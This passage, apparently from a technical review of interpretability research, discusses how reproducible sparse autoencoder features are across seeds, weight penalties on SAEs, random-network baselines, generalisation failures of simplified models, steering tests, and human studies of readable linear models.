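A pattern that belongs to the network should reappear when the analysis is rerun with a different random seed. Checking this for SAEs requires matching units between runs, because code units have no order. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, pair the units of two SAEs one to one to maximise their average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder columns. They count a unit as shared if it has the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

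Two SAEs, each with about 32,000 code units, were trained on one layer of Pythia-160M using the same text in the same order but different random starting weights. Only 42% of their units counted as shared. Among nine such SAEs, about 35% of the units in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Two SAEs with 131,000 units, trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of their units.

Agreement was higher between smaller SAEs and between SAEs trained for longer. It was also higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Earlier studies had found over 90% agreement on GPT-2, but with smaller SAEs that used L1.

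A feature can be meaningful even if another run doesn't find it. In one run, a feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a short explanation predicted its activity well. The feature matched to it in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and an unrelated meaning. Shared features were easier to explain on average, but each run evidently missed some interpretable ones. Paulo and Belrose therefore regard an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

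High agreement can also be misleading. Other researchers got good results when they matched features between SAEs on neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. Paulo and Belrose learned from the developers that these SAEs all started from the same random seed, and they think the good results probably depend on this. Reproducibility is not enough by itself, as in Kia and colleagues' definition of interpretability.

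### A weight penalty on sparse autoencoders

In an SAE, the usual sparsity penalty applies to the code and leaves the two weight matrices free. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tested whether penalising the matrices too would make the features more reproducible. Their L2 version adds this term to the training loss:

λ_w (‖W_enc‖² + ‖W_dec‖²)

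The main experiments keep every decoder column at length 1, as is common. This makes the second part of the penalty constant, so the penalty affects only the encoder.

On images of handwritten digits, the share of live units that met Paulo and Belrose's definition rose from 1.7% without a weight penalty to 14.1% with L1 and 22.5% with L2. The increase depended on starting the decoder as the transpose of the encoder. When their starting weights were unrelated, the share with L2 was only 2.9%.

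The researchers then trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M with three random seeds. The table compares the two versions with 40 active units per input. A unit counts as live if its encoder weights and decoder column have a cosine similarity above 0.1.

| Measure | No weight penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Live code units | 16,384 | 1,699 |
| Live units shared across seeds | Under 2% | About 35% |
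| Valid explanations in a sample of 300 live units | 300 | 185 |

The penalty killed about 90% of the units. A likely reason is that the reconstruction error gives no gradient to units outside the top k, so rarely used units are updated almost entirely by the penalty, which keeps shrinking them. Of the 300 surviving units in the sample, 115 had no valid explanation. For the rest, the average interpretability score was essentially the same as without the penalty.

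The percentages make the gain in agreement look much larger than it is, because the number of live units fell so much. The number of shared features rose from fewer than 330 (2% of 16,384) to about 600 (35% of 1,699).

The experiment lacks an important control, an SAE with about 1,700 units and no weight penalty. Paulo and Belrose's finding that smaller SAEs agree more suggests this control might do just as well. Jedryszek and Crook suspect it would learn largely the same features, and leave the comparison to future work. If they are right, the penalty is mainly an automatic way to choose the size of the dictionary. That would be useful, because designers now have to find a suitable size by trial and error, but it would not show that small weights are more interpretable.

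### Comparison with random networks

Language models produce the interpretability scores in these studies. One model reads the texts that activate a unit most strongly and writes a short explanation. A model then uses the explanation to predict where else the unit is active, and the score measures how often the predictions are correct. A high score shows that the unit's activity is easy to describe, but the unit may not reflect anything the network learned.

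Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of these models with random weights. As a negative control, they also gave the trained models a new random vector each time a word fragment appeared.

The negative control scored near chance, as expected. But in many settings, especially in larger models, the random, untrained copies scored about as well as the trained models. In one such copy of the largest model, for example, a unit responded to the word "papers". That unit is easy to explain, even though recognising one word requires no learned computation.

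A short calculation shows how a random matrix can produce readable features. Suppose the input is x = Dz + ε, where z is a sparse list of features, the columns of D are their directions, and ε is noise. Multiplying by any matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The sparse list z is unchanged, and only the directions differ. Language is sparse in this way before any network processes it, because most words and topics are absent from most texts. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks with ReLU can make their inputs sparser, but they did not settle whether this matters more than the sparsity already in language.

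A sparse, readable code is therefore weak evidence of learned computation, because the data alone can produce it. Heap and colleagues leave open whether SAEs find something more in trained models. They also used entropy to measure how widely each unit's activity spreads over different word fragments. Entropy is zero for a unit that responds to a single fragment and 2 bits for one that responds equally to four. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, while in random copies the units mostly kept responding to one or a few fragments. High entropy alone doesn't show learned computation, because the meaningless units of the negative control also had it.

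The sparsity of the Jacobian, as noted earlier, also separates trained networks from randomised ones.

The choice of random network matters too. Heap and colleagues found that random networks whose matrices matched the trained ones in mean and variance resembled the trained model more closely than the untrained model did. A difference between a network before and after training can therefore come partly from the size of its weights. A ridge penalty changes that size, so a fair test of it needs random matrices on the same scale.

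Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE and kept the language model intact. In one version, they froze the decoder's columns at their random starting values. In another, they froze the encoder's weights at theirs. In a "soft" version, they let each decoder column change only if its cosine similarity with its starting direction stayed at or above 0.8.

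These baselines were nearly as interpretable as fully trained SAEs on Gemma 2, scoring 0.87 against 0.90. They also did nearly as well when a classifier used a single code unit to recognise a concept, with an accuracy of 0.69 against 0.72. With tens of thousands of units, some will match any given concept by chance.

The result is weaker than it seems for reconstruction, because only the soft version came close to the trained SAE. It explained 79% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for the trained SAE and about 60% for the two fully frozen versions. A cosine of 0.8 also leaves considerable room for learning, since up to 36% of a column's squared length can point in a learned direction.

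An experiment with known features shows more clearly that an SAE can explain much of the variance without finding the features. Korznikov and colleagues generated signals in 100 dimensions from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the right number of code units. When all features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions (one found 3 of the 3,200). The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK found 43% and the other types 7% to 9%, almost all of them common features.

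### Behaviour on new data

Descrambling, SAEs and sparse factorisations all depend on sample inputs, so a description that reproduces the network on similar data may fail elsewhere.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), using small transformers that complete strings of balanced brackets. The strings had 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep, and the model had to close the most recent bracket still open. The team simplified the model by taking an SVD of an attention head's keys and queries and keeping only the strongest directions.

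The simplified model used only four directions and made nearly the same predictions as the original model on familiar bracket structures. On new structures, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Someone who had studied only the four directions would have underestimated what the original model could do.

The team also replaced the attention pattern with one that uses only the highest-scoring position. This simplification matched the original on both familiar and new structures, but it made the opposite error on strings nested more deeply than any in training, where it was slightly more accurate than the original. A simplification can therefore match the original on one kind of new data but not on another.

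The strongest directions partly encoded whether the nesting depth was odd or even, which is often enough to find the right bracket in familiar strings. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the network may represent other features more weakly, even though it needs them for harder cases. An SVD discards weak directions first, and so do the ridge and nuclear norm penalties. When the penalty is part of training, the network has to work without those directions, so its matrices show what it will use on new data too. If someone instead simplifies the network after training, as in pruning a sparse transformer to a circuit, the simplified version can lack directions that the original uses on new data.

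The team found the same problem in larger models trained on Java code. It reduced one attention head at a time to 16 directions and counted how often the model's correct predictions stayed the same. For names that had appeared earlier in the code, reducing one head left 75% of these predictions unchanged in Java and as few as 61% in programming languages the model had not seen. That head seems to copy earlier words, which requires precise attention. There was no visible gap on more deeply nested Java code.

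Later work found that training data also affects which features an SAE learns. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) reports that features are less consistent across seeds when the SAE is trained on data unlike the model's own training text, and proposes training it on text the model has generated. SAEs trained this way shared more features across seeds than those trained on instruction datasets, but fewer than those trained on ordinary web text, so it is not clear that self-generated text is the best choice.

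### Control by intervention

If a feature's explanation is right, changing the feature should change the model's behaviour in the way the explanation predicts. Jedryszek and Crook tested this by steering Pythia-70M. They added five times a feature's decoder column to the residual stream while the model continued each of three prompts. Another language model then compared the steered text with the unsteered text and rated how evident the feature's concept was from 1 to 5, with 3 meaning no difference. Scores of 4 and 5 counted as success.

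Without the weight penalty, steering succeeded in 57 of 900 attempts, or 6.3%. With L2 it succeeded in 72 of 555, or 13.0%. The L2 figure excludes the 115 features without a valid explanation, since there was no concept to look for. Counting them as failures gives 72 of 900, or 8.0%, and the difference from 6.3% could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.17). The 13.0% rate is relevant to someone who picks features by their explanations, and the 8.0% rate to someone judging the whole dictionary.

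The penalty also slightly raised the correlation between interpretability scores and steering success, from 0.06 to 0.14. Jedryszek and Crook had expected the penalty to reduce side effects by making the decoder's columns more orthogonal, but it hardly changed their orthogonality at the sparsity where they tested steering. They therefore attribute the improvement to the removal of redundant directions, and a smaller SAE might achieve that without a penalty.

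Successfully controlling a network through a feature does not prove that the network uses that feature. Korznikov and colleagues applied an editing test to facts such as Paris being in France. The test copies selected code values from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and a training procedure chooses which code units to copy. The edit succeeds if the model then outputs Japan as the country Paris is in but still outputs French as the language spoken there.

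The best random baseline scored 0.73 on this test, and the trained SAE scored 0.72. Even with completely random decoder columns, the score was 0.57 to 0.62. An experimenter with enough directions and a procedure that searches for the right combination can edit a fact even if no single direction represents it. In a stricter test, the experimenter would choose the units from their explanations before making any edits.

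### Performance of human readers

None of these tests involves a person, although the penalties are meant to help people understand a model. The most detailed experiments with people use small linear models. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four preregistered experiments in which 3,800 online participants estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help.

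The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its weights or only its predictions. Every version made the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so differences between groups came from the presentation. In the first experiment, 1,250 participants guessed what the model would predict. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed most accurately, which supports the idea that fewer weights are easier to read.

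But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model, even though following it would have made their own estimates more accurate. They were also no better at noticing its mistakes. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who saw the weights corrected this error less than people who did not.

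A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result. In a third, participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, and the difference disappeared. In a fourth, the difference returned except when a message pointed out the unusual apartment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights distracted people from the apartment. A reader can therefore pass a test of predicting the model's output and still be worse at judging when to trust it.

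The eight-feature model also had a negative weight for the total number of rooms, to compensate for its correlation with bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers suspect that this confused people, much as a suppressor variable would.

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, compared penalties more directly. They showed 796 people explanations of two models that predict rental prices and asked which model would be more accurate. The explanations were ridge weights, lasso weights, SHAP importance scores, or random numbers as a placebo. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The larger dataset added eight features, most of them categories coded as zeros and ones.

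| Explanation | 19 features | 27 features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5 | 60.2 | 54.8 |
| Ridge weights | 55.1 | 46.7 | 50.9 |
| Lasso weights | 54.1 | 54.3 | 54.2 |
| SHAP scores | 52.6 | 69.5 | 61.6 |

Overall, neither penalty beat the placebo. The placebo group probably scored 60.2% by using another clue on the screen, the displayed error. Choosing the model with the lower error was correct in six of ten cases for the larger dataset and five of ten for the smaller one. Without the placebo group, a score of 60% would have looked like successful interpretation. The number of features shown, from 1 to 19, had no detectable effect. This result doesn't contradict the apartment study, where fewer features helped people predict a model's output, because Dinu and colleagues asked people to choose the better model.

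At least one human study has tested a regularised layer in a deep network. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept a trained network's features and refitted its final layer with an elastic net penalty:

λ[(1 − α)½‖β‖² + α‖β‖_1]

Here β contains the layer's weights, and α sets the balance between the ridge and L1 penalties. In an image network, the refitted layer used 20 to 30 of the 2,048 features for each class, and accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.0% to 72.2%.

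In a test of readability, online workers saw pictures of five features that the layer used for some class, along with their weights, but not the name of the class. They then chose which of three images the model would assign to that class most strongly. They were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the original one. Guessing would give 33.3%.

Both networks had the same features, so the penalty made the combination of features easier to read. Five features are also a much larger share of a layer that uses 20 than of one that uses 2,048. With only the ten largest weights per class, the sparse layer still reached 69.8% accuracy, compared with 58.5% for the original. A short excerpt is therefore a better guide to the sparse layer than to the original, which helps readers with limited time.

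Wong and colleagues tested only the final layer, whose outputs are named classes. Hidden units have no such names, a problem that human studies of SAEs partly address. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), online workers answered 1,000 questions about images that activate different units, and their judgements of similarity agreed well with an automatic score of how uniform those images are. This supports using the score to find units with a consistent meaning, but the workers did not have to predict how the network would use those units.
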